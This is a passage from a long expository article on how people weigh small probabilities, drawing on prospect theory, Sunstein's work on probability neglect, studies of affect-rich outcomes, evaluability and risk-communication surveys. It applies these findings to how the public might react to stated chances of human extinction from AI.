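- (0.204 + 0.930)^(1/0.69) ≈ 1.200
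- 0.204 / 1.200 ≈ 0.170

Converting a weight into a payment also requires an assumption about how the pain of a loss grows with its size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the pain is proportional to the loss raised to the power 0.88, so it grows a little more slowly than the loss. The most a typical student should pay to avoid a possible loss of $200 is therefore $200 × w(p)^(1/0.88). The table compares these predictions with the students' median answers.

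| Stated probability | Weight | Weight ÷ probability | Expected loss | Predicted payment | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.040 | 4.0 | $2 | $5.10 | $3 |
| 10 percent | 0.170 | 1.7 | $20 | $26.70 | $23 |
| 20 percent | 0.257 | 1.3 | $40 | $42.70 | not tested |

Raising the probability from 1 to 20 percent multiplies it by 20 but multiplies the weight by only about 6.5. Most of that increase comes between 1 and 10 percent, where the weight grows by a factor of about 4.3, compared with only 1.5 between 10 and 20 percent.

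The figure for 1 percent is the least reliable of the three. Tversky and Kahneman considered the formula a reasonably good approximation only between 5 and 95 percent. The students' answers at 1 percent were also uneven. They valued a 1 percent chance of losing $200 at $3, or 1.5 times the expected loss, but a 1 percent chance of losing $400 at $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss. Tversky and Kahneman also repeated their 1979 warning that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

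When the chance of a loss was 10 percent or less, 22 of the 25 students usually preferred the certain loss, as the theory predicts, while the other three usually took the gamble. Individual students weren't very consistent either. When they valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55.

The formula cannot represent people who ignore a risk. It gives a one-in-a-million probability a weight about 72 times as large, and the ratio grows as the probability shrinks. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) point out that anyone who followed such a formula would buy full insurance against every sufficiently unlikely loss, even at an unfair price with fixed costs added. Real people often buy none. The curve may describe the bidders who paid too much, but a description of the whole group must also include those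 who paid nothing.

People seem to care about a 1 percent chance when it means they are no longer guaranteed something. In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) surveyed people about a policy with a 1 percent risk that the insurer won't pay a valid claim. Such a policy is worth about 1 percent less on average, but people wanted more than 20 percent off the premium. People seem to value eliminating a risk completely much more than reducing it by the same number of percentage points.

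### Preference, caution or confusion

A curved probability weighting function could reflect people's preferences, their distrust of the stated probability, or their difficulty working out what a gamble is worth. Whether someone who reacts strongly to a 1 percent chance is making a mistake depends on the explanation.

*What are we weighting for?* (2020) treats the curve as a form of caution. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) imagines an observer who announces a probability and a decision-maker who has to act on it. The decision-maker knows that the observer's model might be wrong. For instance, suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the observer is badly mistaken, in which case she would put the probability at 50 percent. When she hears 1 percent, she should act on

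0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0345,

or about 3.5 percent. When she hears 20 percent, the same calculation gives 21.5 percent. Her working probability rises only about 6.2 times while the stated probability rises 20 times, which happens to be close to the figure from the 1992 formula. In this invented case she has made no error at all.

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber emphasise cognitive uncertainty, which they define in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* as people's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences. Someone can trust the 10 percent figure completely and still not know whether avoiding a 10 percent chance of losing $200 is worth $15 or $40. In experiments published in 2023, Enke and Graeber found that people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to changes in probability. Their answers stayed closer to the middle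 of the range, which makes small chances look overweighted and large ones underweighted.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to remove risk from the problem. He showed participants 100 boxes. In one gamble, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 were empty, and participants would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the gamble's "mirror", they would instead receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain, so they had no good reason to value it at any other amount. Yet participants overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, about as strongly as they did with the gambles. The people who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to show the strongest probability weighting. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk comes from mistakes in handling complicated descriptions.

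Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu disputed Oprea's conclusion in a 2025 reanalysis of his data, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*. They found that 75 percent of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25 percent, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and still valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of Oprea's participants had valued some gamble below a plainly worse one, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

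Simonsohn also showed how confusion can imitate probability weighting. Suppose the possible answers run from $0 to $25 and a fifth of participants answer at random, averaging $12.50. The rest answer correctly. For a 10 percent chance of $25, the average answer will be

0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50,

which is too high. For a 90 percent chance, it will be $20.50 instead of $22.50, which is too low. No individual in this example weights probabilities at all, and the median answers are correct.

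Oprea replied in March 2025 that using the median had made his result disappear. In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, he reported that, on average, even the participants with no errors overvalued and undervalued mirrors in the familiar pattern, and he argued that the median summarised their answers poorly. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the median. Like the problem with the insurance bids, their dispute arises because the mean and the median reflect different people's answers when some people answer correctly and others are far off.

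The critics have the better case on how well participants understood the mirrors, but they haven't shown that confusion is unimportant elsewhere. Simonsohn accepts that earlier researchers paid too little attention to it. The way a researcher asks for a value also seems to matter. The researcher can ask what certain amount is as good as a 10 percent chance of $100, or what chance of $100 is as good as $10 for certain. Someone who is unsure and gives answers closer to the middle of the range might say $20 to the first question, as if 10 percent were a large chance, but 20 percent to the second, as if that were a small chance. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) derives this reversal from a model in which people find some comparisons harder than others, and cites evidence of such inconsistencies in real answers.

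Researchers also debate how to tell a mistake from a preference. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods: identifying specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and looking for the same pattern where it is clearly wrong, as Oprea did with mirrors. In their experiments on risky choice, the three methods gave different results about which choices were mistakes. Researchers do not yet agree on how to determine how much of the curve is error.

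Oprea's lowest probability was 10 percent, so his data don't show what happens at 1 percent. Knowing what causes the curve matters most for predicting how people will react when the question changes. If the cause is uncertainty about how to answer, unsure people should move towards 4 on a seven-point worry scale, just as they move towards the middle of a list of prices. A clearer question would then reduce the distortion, but it wouldn't remove caution about the source.

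### Learning the odds from description and from experience

These participants all read the probabilities, but people also learn about risks by living with them, which can have the opposite effect on how they judge rare events. A newcomer who reads that her street floods in 1 percent of years has learned the risk from a description. Her neighbour has lived there for 20 years, and there is an 82 percent chance that he has not seen it flood in that time.

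In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared learning odds by reading them with learning them by experience. One group read about pairs of options, such as a sure loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The other group saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced, before making a single choice that counted. In this example, almost two-thirds of the people who read the odds chose the sure loss, compared with fewer than a third of those who had sampled the buttons.

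Small samples are an obvious reason. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss of 32 (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), in which case the button looks harmless. People who have never come across a rare event may act as if it were rarer than it is, even if they weight everything correctly.

In a 2018 meta-analysis covering more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices, Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed that people choose differently when odds are described to them than when they learn the odds from experience. They found that small samples were the largest cause of this gap, but some of it remained even when people's samples matched the true odds almost exactly. The size of the gap also depended on the options, including whether one of them was certain.

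A rare event can seem less remote when its probability is given for a longer period. If years are independent, a 1 percent chance of a flood each year is about a 26 percent chance of at least one flood in 30 years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, note that presenting the cumulative figure may encourage people to buy flood insurance. They consider it an open question whether the effect lasts, partly because there is evidence that people sometimes ignore the probabilities they read. A p(doom) is often already a cumulative figure, and would probably sound much less alarming as a yearly one.

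### What to expect from a stated chance of extinction

Nobody can learn the odds of human extinction from experience, because everyone alive would have seen only days without it whether the yearly chance was one in a million or one in ten. People can learn the risk only from descriptions, and they tend to overweight rare events when they learn about them that way. But they do have experience of AI, and of warnings that nothing terrible has followed so far. Someone who takes each uneventful year as evidence of safety may react less to the same stated probability later.

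The insurance bids suggest that if people were told the chance was 1 percent, some would treat it as zero and others would react far more strongly than the number seems to justify. An average worry rating in the middle of the scale might therefore describe hardly anyone. The division should be smaller at 10 and 20 percent, because the bids in the $4 experiment split only at the lowest probability. Disagreement among experts makes the figure ambiguous. In the large-stakes experiment, fewer people paid nothing when the probability was ambiguous, and the others were willing to pay more.

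Among people who don't dismiss the risk, the 1992 weights predict that a 20 percent risk produces a reaction about 6.5 times as strong as a 1 percent risk does, but only 1.5 times as strong as a 10 percent risk does. Strong emotion may make these differences even smaller. The same weights imply that reducing the chance of extinction from 1 percent to zero would seem about five times as valuable as reducing it from 20 to 19 percent, although both save the same number of lives on average.

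Weights estimated from possible losses of a few hundred dollars must be extrapolated a long way to apply to the death of everyone. Insurance is also an imperfect comparison, because nobody would be left to collect on a policy against extinction. People could only pay for prevention, which protects them whether or not they contribute, so someone who offers nothing may be worried but expect governments or AI companies to pay. Asking people to rate their worry avoids that problem. If the ratings of people told the chance is 1 percent cluster around a single moderate value, with few at either end, the prediction of a divided public is wrong.

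## Probability neglect in the electric shock experiment

Participants in the insurance experiments stood to lose money. Most people don't dread losing a few dollars, and it's easy to multiply a sum of money by a probability. A painful or frightening outcome stirs more dread and is harder to multiply in this way. Psychologists use the word "affect" for emotion, and they call outcomes affect-rich if they stir strong feelings and affect-poor if they don't.

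### A kiss, a holiday and an electric shock

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked whether people respond differently to a probability when the outcome evokes strong emotion. In one experiment, people imagined choosing between kissing their favourite film star and receiving some cash. Most preferred the cash when they were certain to get the prize they chose, but most preferred the kiss when they had only a small chance of getting it. The two prizes were equally likely in each case, so prospect theory predicts that the preference would not change.

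Rottenstreich and Hsee also compared a coupon towards tuition fees with a coupon towards a summer holiday in Europe. The probability of winning had less effect on how much people valued the holiday coupon.

The electric shock experiment is the one that other researchers quote most when they discuss fear. Some participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Others imagined one with a chance of a $20 penalty. Everyone stated the most they would pay to avoid taking part. One group read that the chance was 1 percent and another that it was 99 percent. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports their median answers:

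| Outcome | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 times |

A straight line through each pair of answers splits the payment into a fixed part, which people pay because the outcome is possible at all, and a part that grows with the probability p:

- shock: $6.97 + $3.06 × p
- penalty: $0.83 + $17.35 × p

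The fixed part is nearly all of the $7 and about 70 percent of the $10 that people would pay to avoid the shock. For the penalty, it is less than 5 percent of the $18, and the line is almost six times as steep. A straight line fits any two points, so these equations describe only the answers people gave, not what they would pay at probabilities in between.

People would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock as to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, but when the chance was 99 percent, they would pay only about half as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss. The shock simply being worse than losing $20 can't explain both results. If people multiplied how bad an outcome is by a weight that depended only on its probability, the ratio between the two payments would be the same at both probabilities.

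Payments to avoid the penalty weren't proportional to the probability either. The expected loss is 20 cents at 1 percent and $19.80 at 99 percent. The median payment was five times the expected loss at 1 percent and slightly below it at 99 percent. This is the usual pattern of probability weighting, and it was much more extreme for the shock.

Another possible explanation is that people don't know what avoiding a shock is worth. Someone baffled by the question may write down $7 or $10 whatever the probability is, just as people who are unsure of their decisions in money gambles respond less to changes in the odds.

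### Why a vivid outcome could flatten the response

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee assume that people's preferences depend on the feelings possible outcomes arouse, and that two outcomes worth the same amount of money can arouse very different amounts of feeling. Someone who hears about a 1 percent chance of a shock imagines the pain, and it isn't a hundredth as bad as the pain she would imagine if the shock were certain. Her reaction should therefore jump when the chance goes from zero to 1 percent, then change little until the shock is almost certain. The probability weighting curve should be steeper at both ends and flatter in the middle for affect-rich outcomes, meaning those that arouse strong feelings.

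In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) made a broader case against theories in which people choose by combining the desirability of each outcome with its likelihood, arguing that the emotions people feel while deciding also matter. Sunstein takes two results from their review. In experiments where people waited through a countdown to an electric shock, their bodies reacted more strongly if they expected a more intense shock, but no more strongly if the shock was more likely. In a study of risky investments, the probabilities of gain and loss affected the prices people would pay but hardly affected how much they said they worried.

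### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome is and pay too little attention to how likely it is. Despite the name, he accepts that large differences in probability often change what people do, but he argues that when strong emotions are involved, these differences affect behavior far less than standard theory predicts.

Sunstein also distinguishes probability neglect from the effect of vivid examples on perceived probability. After watching a film about a plane crash, someone may come to think that crashes are common. She is then using a probability, though a mistaken one. Someone who neglects probability may agree that crashes are extremely rare and still refuse to fly. Sunstein admits that it is often hard to tell which is happening. A survey that measures only worry can't distinguish the two.

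Some of his evidence comes from studies that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a naturally occurring gas that can build up in houses. People who read about nuclear waste responded the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1,000,000. They also felt more threatened than people who read about an identical risk from radon. The difference between the two sources had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced this effect, but it was still nearly as large as that of a 2,000-fold difference. However, people may reasonably object more to radiation that a company has imposed on them, so not all of this effect is neglect.

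Sunstein tested probability neglect more directly by asking 83 University of Chicago law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two probabilities and one of two descriptions. The plain description only mentioned cancer, while the gruesome one called it "intensely painful" and said it ate away at the internal organs. The students chose from $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, and $800 or more.

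| Risk | Plain description: mean (median) | Gruesome description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

Students facing the tenfold higher risk would pay 2.7 times as much on average when the description was plain, but only 1.8 times as much when it was gruesome. Sunstein had predicted a difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant, and each group had only about 21 students. The difference also nearly disappears in dollars, since the higher risk added $123 to the average payment with the plain description and $108 with the gruesome one.

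The medians seem to give a clearer result, because the median quadrupled in the plain condition and stayed the same in the gruesome one. But the students couldn't choose an amount between $100 and $200, so two groups with quite different views could both have a median of $100. Sunstein warns against reading too much into the medians.

The experiment does provide good evidence against complete neglect, since students responded to the probability, though far less than in proportion to it. Across both descriptions, they would pay a little over twice as much to eliminate the higher risk, a statistically significant difference.

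Vivid descriptions can raise the amount people will pay to avoid a risk. *Fear Itself*, a Reason magazine article about research by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, reports that law students at Harvard and Chicago would pay about $60 on average to avoid a one-in-a-million cancer risk when the question was plain and about $210 when it was gruesome. This result alone doesn't show that they neglected the probability, because they may have sensibly thought it was worth paying more to avoid an agonising cancer than an ordinary one.

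### What Sunstein wants governments to do

Sunstein mainly worries that frightened voters will demand expensive regulation of remote dangers and that governments will supply it. He wants institutions that direct the most effort to serious risks. He finds some support for this in American court decisions that require agencies to show a risk is "significant" before regulating it.

He doesn't think officials should always do what a sensible individual would do. A person can reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face that risk, a regulator should expect 400 of them to suffer the harm. He also counts fear as a harm, because it is unpleasant and leads people to take wasteful precautions. A regulation that mainly calms people could be justified if the relief is worth more than the regulation costs.

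Sunstein bases his advice on communication on probability neglect. A government that wants people to take a real danger seriously should describe the worst case instead of quoting statistics. If it wants them to stop worrying about a tiny risk, it may do better to change the subject or talk about the benefits of taking the risk than to repeat how small it is. He gives the example of President Bush, who encouraged Americans to fly after the attacks of September 2001 by presenting it as patriotic rather than by emphasising that an attack on any given flight was improbable.

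### The failed replication of the kiss experiment

The kiss experiment has not replicated well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated it in a project that tested 28 published findings, using plans that were registered and peer-reviewed in advance. The project had 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and each experiment was run in about half of the samples.

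People were less likely to prefer the kiss when the prizes were uncertain, the opposite of the original result. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an online catalogue of replications, gives an effect size of −0.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.13 to −0.03. The odds of choosing the kiss when it was uncertain were 0.87 times the odds when it was certain. For example, if half of the participants chose a certain kiss, about 47 percent would choose an uncertain one.

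FORRT records the replication as a failure and lists no other replications of the 2001 paper. The replication was part of *Many Labs 2*, which found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for only 15 of the 28 findings it tested.

Klein and colleagues' result is about an attractive prize, so it doesn't directly refute the finding about electric shocks. Kissing a film star may also have aroused less feeling in some of their samples than in the original participants. But Rottenstreich and Hsee used one theory to predict both results, and a very large test of one prediction found the opposite effect. The shock result, with its $7 and $10 payments, therefore deserves less confidence than its fame suggests.

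### Ignoring probability or responding to it less

Someone who neglects probability completely would react identically to a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance. Someone with reduced sensitivity would react more strongly to 20 percent, but the difference would be smaller than for an affect-poor outcome. The median payments to avoid a shock rose slightly with probability, but we can't tell from these medians or the average insurance bids how individuals responded.

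Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, looked for the rule each person follows to choose between risks. They first asked 40 students at the University of Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, ranging from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different side effects, and between pairs of money losses that matched the amounts they had named.

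Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15 percent chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10 percent chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are

- drug A: 0.15 × 20 = 3.00 francs
- drug B: 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs.

Expected value favours drug B. A student who follows the minimax rule, which ignores the probabilities and only avoids the worse outcome, will choose drug A because fever is less bad than insomnia. When the options are prizes, the equivalent rule is to choose the better prize regardless of the odds.

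The students reversed their preferences between the drugs and the matching money losses 46 percent of the time. Pachur and colleagues repeated the comparison twice, once with 80 students who could win hotel extras such as a sea view and once with 96 students who considered the side effects. The table shows the share of students each rule described best. For the remaining students, neither rule did better than guessing.

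| Study | Money: expected value | Money: ignores probability | Affect-rich: expected value | Affect-rich: ignores probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, 40 students | 60% | 5% | 30% | 45% |
| Hotel extras, 80 students | 94% | 4% | 59% | 39% |
| Side effects, 96 students | 73% | 21% | 20% | 76% |

Students in the last study by Pachur and colleagues did look at the probabilities of side effects, although the evidence for complete neglect looks strong. The study hid every outcome and probability behind a box on a computer and recorded which boxes the students clicked to open. For money losses, they opened probability boxes about as often as outcome boxes, roughly 5.5 times each per choice. For side effects, they opened probability boxes slightly less often than outcome boxes, 4.0 times compared with 4.5. Probabilities still made up 47 percent of what they looked at for side effects,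 so they were almost certainly aware of the numbers.

The comparison in the table also does not allow for people who use probabilities but give them distorted weights, and so follow neither expected value nor minimax. When Pachur and colleagues added prospect theory to the comparison and analysed all the students' choices together, it explained the choices between side effects about as well as minimax, which ignores probability, and the choices between hotel extras better than minimax did.

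The tie arose because the best-fitting weighting curve for the side effects was almost completely flat, so every probability between zero and one received nearly the same weight. A person with such a curve makes the same choices as a person who ignores probability, so their choices can't be used to tell them apart.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, gave 82 students many more choices, 44 between drugs and 44 between money losses, to fit the rules to each student separately. Among students who saw only the names of the side effects, prospect theory best described the choices of 95 percent when they chose between money losses. When they chose between drugs, prospect theory was best for 29 percent and minimax for 31 percent, while neither rule did better than guessing for the other 40 percent. Complete neglect therefore seems to describe a minority, and the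 largest group chose in a way the researchers couldn't identify.

Suter and colleagues also tested the objection that side effects are harder to combine with a percentage than money losses are, because they are described in words rather than numbers. They showed half of the students their own price next to each side effect, such as "fever (15 Sfr)", but this made no detectable difference to how often students chose the option with the better expected value. When they compared outcomes of the same kind, they found that students were also less sensitive to the probability of money losses that would upset them more. The format of the question is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

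A more serious problem is that the prices may not reflect how bad people think the outcomes are. A student might think a week of memory loss would be fifty times as bad as a week of fatigue, but pay 10 francs to avoid the fatigue and only 100 to avoid the memory loss, because that's all she can spare. If she then accepts a much higher chance of fatigue to avoid a small chance of memory loss, the analysis may classify her as ignoring probability even though she weighed it carefully. Makani (2024), summarising this research, describes decisions about affect-rich outcomes as less adaptive. That description is fair only if the prices capture how bad people think the outcomes are, and Suter and colleagues acknowledge that the prices may not do so perfectly.

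Their estimates nevertheless give an idea of what reduced sensitivity might look like. They used a weighting function with two parameters,

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

where a lower γ makes the curve flatter in the middle and a higher δ raises all of it. Among students who didn't see prices next to the side effects, γ averaged 0.49 for money losses and 0.34 for side effects, while δ averaged 1.72 and 5.58. Those averages imply the following weights:

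| Stated probability | Money loss | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 10 percent | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 20 percent | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Weight at 20 percent ÷ weight at 1 percent | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Complete neglect would make the last ratio exactly 1. The estimates of δ for side effects varied widely between students, and some students' responses fitted no rule, so these weights describe the group only roughly. Still, a person with such weights could respond to every increase in probability and seem almost indifferent to it.

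The distinction matters for communicating risks. Pachur and colleagues point out that if people overweight a small chance of something awful, it may help to draw attention away from the probability. If people ignore the probability, it makes more sense to draw attention to it, for example with a picture of 100 figures in which the affected ones are coloured. Sunstein's advice to change the subject would suit people who overweight the probability better than those who ignore it.

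*Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* notes that researchers have often used hypothetical medicines to study affect-rich choices. The outcomes in these studies, such as fever and insomnia, are mild compared with the disasters that interest Sunstein. If sensitivity to probability keeps falling as outcomes become more upsetting, people may respond even less to how likely a real catastrophe is, but these experiments can't confirm that.

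### Extinction as a vivid or an abstract outcome

An electric shock happens to one person, who can imagine how it would feel. Human extinction is harder to imagine. Some people may picture their children dying, while others may think of extinction as something that happens to species in a biology textbook. People can also say they dread extinction without picturing anything in particular.

If people imagine extinction vividly, they should react similarly to a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance of it. On a straight line through the shock payments, going from 1 to 20 percent raises the payment from $7 to about $7.60, or 8 percent, and the weights for side effects rise by about 44 percent. Under complete neglect, neither would rise. If extinction is abstract to people, the money results are the better guide, and the stated probability should matter much more. Over the same range, the payment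 to avoid the $20 penalty rises from $1 to about $4.30 on the corresponding line, and the weights for money losses triple.

The speaker can influence which of these happens. A warning that describes how an AI might kill people should cause more worry at a 1 percent risk than a bare statistic does, but worry should increase less as the risk rises from 1 to 20 percent. The size of the risk should also affect worry less than it affects choices, as it did in the study of investments.

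A flat response to p(doom) would not necessarily be irrational. Sunstein allows that it may be sensible to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability to it, and many listeners may think p(doom) is such a case. They would be rejecting the number rather than accepting it and then neglecting it.

The failed replication and the mild outcomes in the Basel studies make this prediction uncertain, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could tell one group that the chance of extinction is 1 percent and another that it is 20 percent, and give half of each group a graphic description and the other half a plain one. The prediction is wrong if the stated chance affects people who read the graphic description as much as those who read the plain one.

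## Whether people can tell one small probability from another

People might respond weakly to a probability because of strong emotion, or simply because they can't tell whether the number is large or small. A woman who learns that her local chemical plant has a 1 in 1 million chance of a deadly leak may have no idea whether that is low for a chemical plant. She might be just as unsure if the figure were 1 in 10 million.

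### Three chemical plants

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, asked lay people to judge a chemical plant where an accident could release a deadly substance. The chance of a release was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures judged the plant much the same whichever figure they saw, although the highest chance was 100 times the lowest.

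If two towns each had such a plant, and residents knew only their own plant's figure, both towns might campaign equally hard for better protection. Neither would be contradicting itself, but a government that listened equally to both would spend as much on the safer plant as on the more dangerous one.

Kunreuther and his colleagues also gave people other risks for comparison, such as deaths in car accidents, to see whether this helped them tell which plants were safer. They concluded that people need "fairly rich context information" to judge differences between such low probabilities. In particular, people seem to need scenarios with known probabilities that evoke their own feelings of risk. A statistic about car deaths won't help much if they have no feeling for that number either.

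Lightning and house fires can show what such a scale might look like. EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), the proceedings of a workshop, gives the yearly chance of dying from a lightning strike as 2 in 10 million and of dying in a fire as 1.5 in 100,000. Suppose the plant's figures are also yearly, and that a release would certainly kill the woman who lives next door. Her risk from the plant is then

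- half her risk from lightning, if the chance of a release is 1 in 10 million
- five times her risk from lightning, if it is 1 in 1 million
- two-thirds of her risk from fire, if it is 1 in 100,000.

Comparing the risk from an industrial plant with the risk from lightning or fires works only if people know roughly how dangerous lightning and fires are. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people tend to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Someone who thinks lightning kills far more people than it does will still worry too much about a plant half as dangerous as lightning.

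### Evaluability

Kunreuther and his colleagues explained their results using Christopher Hsee's concept of evaluability, which is how easily someone can judge whether a number is good or bad when they see it alone.

Most phone buyers don't know whether a battery capacity of 4,000 milliamp-hours is generous. If a shop has only one phone, with that capacity, they will probably judge the phone by its screen or price. If the phone beside it has 5,000 milliamp-hours, they can see that its battery is better, though they still may not know whether the difference is worth paying for. Capacity therefore affects buyers' choice between two phones more than their opinion of either phone alone.

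Probabilities such as 1 in 1 million are like battery capacities in this respect, so evaluability predicts that the probability should matter much more when each participant sees several probabilities than when each sees only one.

If fear alone made people neglect the probability of a chemical release, comparing it with the probability of a car crash should not help, because the release is just as deadly after the comparison. The comparison did help, which suggests that people had wanted to use the probability but hadn't known what to make of it. Fear may still have weakened their response to some extent.

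People can rank two probabilities incorrectly even when they see them together, especially if the denominators differ. In a survey by the risk researchers James Hammitt and John Graham, 32 percent of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Alan Krupnick and his co-authors, who discuss this survey in the workshop proceedings, say researchers can largely avoid the problem by using the same denominator throughout.

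### Paying for twice as much safety

Regulators often want to know how much people would pay for a small improvement in safety, so that they can compare the benefits of a rule with its costs. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average the reduction prevents one death, for which the group would pay $1 million in total. Economists call this the value of a statistical life:

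payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/10,000) = $1 million.

A reduction of 2 in 10,000 prevents two deaths on average among 10,000 people, so each person should be willing to pay nearly $200. The first $100 leaves them a little poorer, but with sums this small that should lower their offer only slightly. If they offer only $110, the value of a statistical life falls to $550,000, and the regulator's estimate then depends on the size of the reduction used in the survey.

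This benchmark is harder to dispute than expected value in general. Death is so bad that someone may reasonably pay a great deal to avoid a small chance of it. But both reductions lower the chance of the same death, so its badness is no reason to pay almost the same amount for both.

In surveys, the amount people say they would pay for safety has often risen far less than in proportion to the reduction in risk. Hammitt and Graham asked people what they would pay for air bags. According to EPA's proceedings, people would pay only 23 percent more for a risk reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for one of 5 in 10,000, when a proportional response would have been 100 percent more. In a version with higher starting risks, they would pay 6 percent more for a reduction of 15 in 10,000 than for one of 10 in 10,000, instead of 50 percent more. An earlier survey by Michael Jones-Lee and his colleagues asked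 people how much of an imagined £200 for a bus trip they would spend on a safer bus. They would not pay significantly more for a reduction of 7 in 100,000 than for one of 1 in 100,000.

Hammitt and Graham tried to make the probabilities easier to understand by translating them into time. For instance, they compared a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year. This did not change how strongly payments responded to the size of the risk reduction, perhaps because 105 minutes in a year is nearly as hard to judge as 20 in 100,000.

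Pictures worked better at helping people tell small probabilities apart. *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) surveyed Americans about a side-impact air bag that would lower their yearly chance of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Some started from a risk of 2.0 in 10,000 and others from 2.5 in 10,000, so the air bag reduced the risk by twice as much for the second group. Each person considered only one reduction. An interviewer asked by telephone whether they would buy the air bag at a certain price, then asked about a higher price if they said yes or a lower one if they said no.

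Three groups each received a different visual aid by post before the interview, and a fourth received none. Two of the aids were ladders of risks, one with a linear scale and the other with a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the risk by the same amount. Both ladders showed familiar dangers such as lightning and fire, and compared 1 in 10,000 to one death in a small town. The third aid was a large sheet with 25,000 dots, on which the larger reduction equals two and a half dots and the smaller equals one and a quarter.

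The table gives preliminary results from 1,104 interviews. A ratio of 1 would mean people paid the same for both reductions, and a ratio of 2 would mean their payments were proportional to the size of the reduction. The 95 percent confidence intervals follow from the standard errors in the preliminary paper.

| Visual aid | People | Payment for larger reduction ÷ payment for smaller | 95 percent interval |
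|---|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | 1.10 | 0.75 to 1.62 |
| Linear scale | 288 | 1.37 | 0.93 to 2.04 |
| Logarithmic scale | 264 | 1.65 | 1.12 to 2.44 |
| 25,000 dots | 275 | 1.92 | 1.28 to 2.89 |

People shown no picture would pay about 10 percent more for twice the safety, which is statistically indistinguishable from no increase, while people shown the dots would pay 92 percent more. The confidence intervals overlap too much to show that the dots worked better than the logarithmic scale, and the difference between the dots and no aid is only borderline significant.

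In the published article, Corso and colleagues reported that payments rose with the size of the reduction in all three groups with a visual aid, but not in the group without one. Only the groups shown the logarithmic scale or the dots gave payments consistent with proportionality to the reduction. The published and preliminary results disagree only on the linear scale, for which the preliminary estimate was too uncertain to show whether payments varied with the size of the reduction at all.

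People surveyed about safety are sometimes sensitive to the size of a small risk. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) found that respondents in both Canada and the United States would pay more for larger reductions. Surveys may also exaggerate how insensitive people are. Sunstein expects market pressures to ensure that risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are treated differently, even when individuals in surveys barely distinguish them. For example, an insurer that charged the same premium for both would lose its safer customers to a competitor. People who hear about a catastrophe on the news have neither a mailed sheet of dots nor a market price to help them judge the probability.

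### The same danger per trip, per year or per lifetime

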